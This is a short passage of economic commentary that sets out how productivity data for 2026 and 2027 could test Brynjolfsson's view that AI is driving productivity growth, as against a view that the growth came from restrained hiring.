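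The next two years of productivity data should help test Brynjolfsson's interpretation. If firms are now benefiting from AI, productivity growth should stay well above 1.4% in 2026 and 2027, with the largest gains in the industries that use AI most. If productivity rose only because employers held back on hiring while sales stayed strong, growth should fall back once they start recruiting again, and industries that use AI heavily should have no particular lead.
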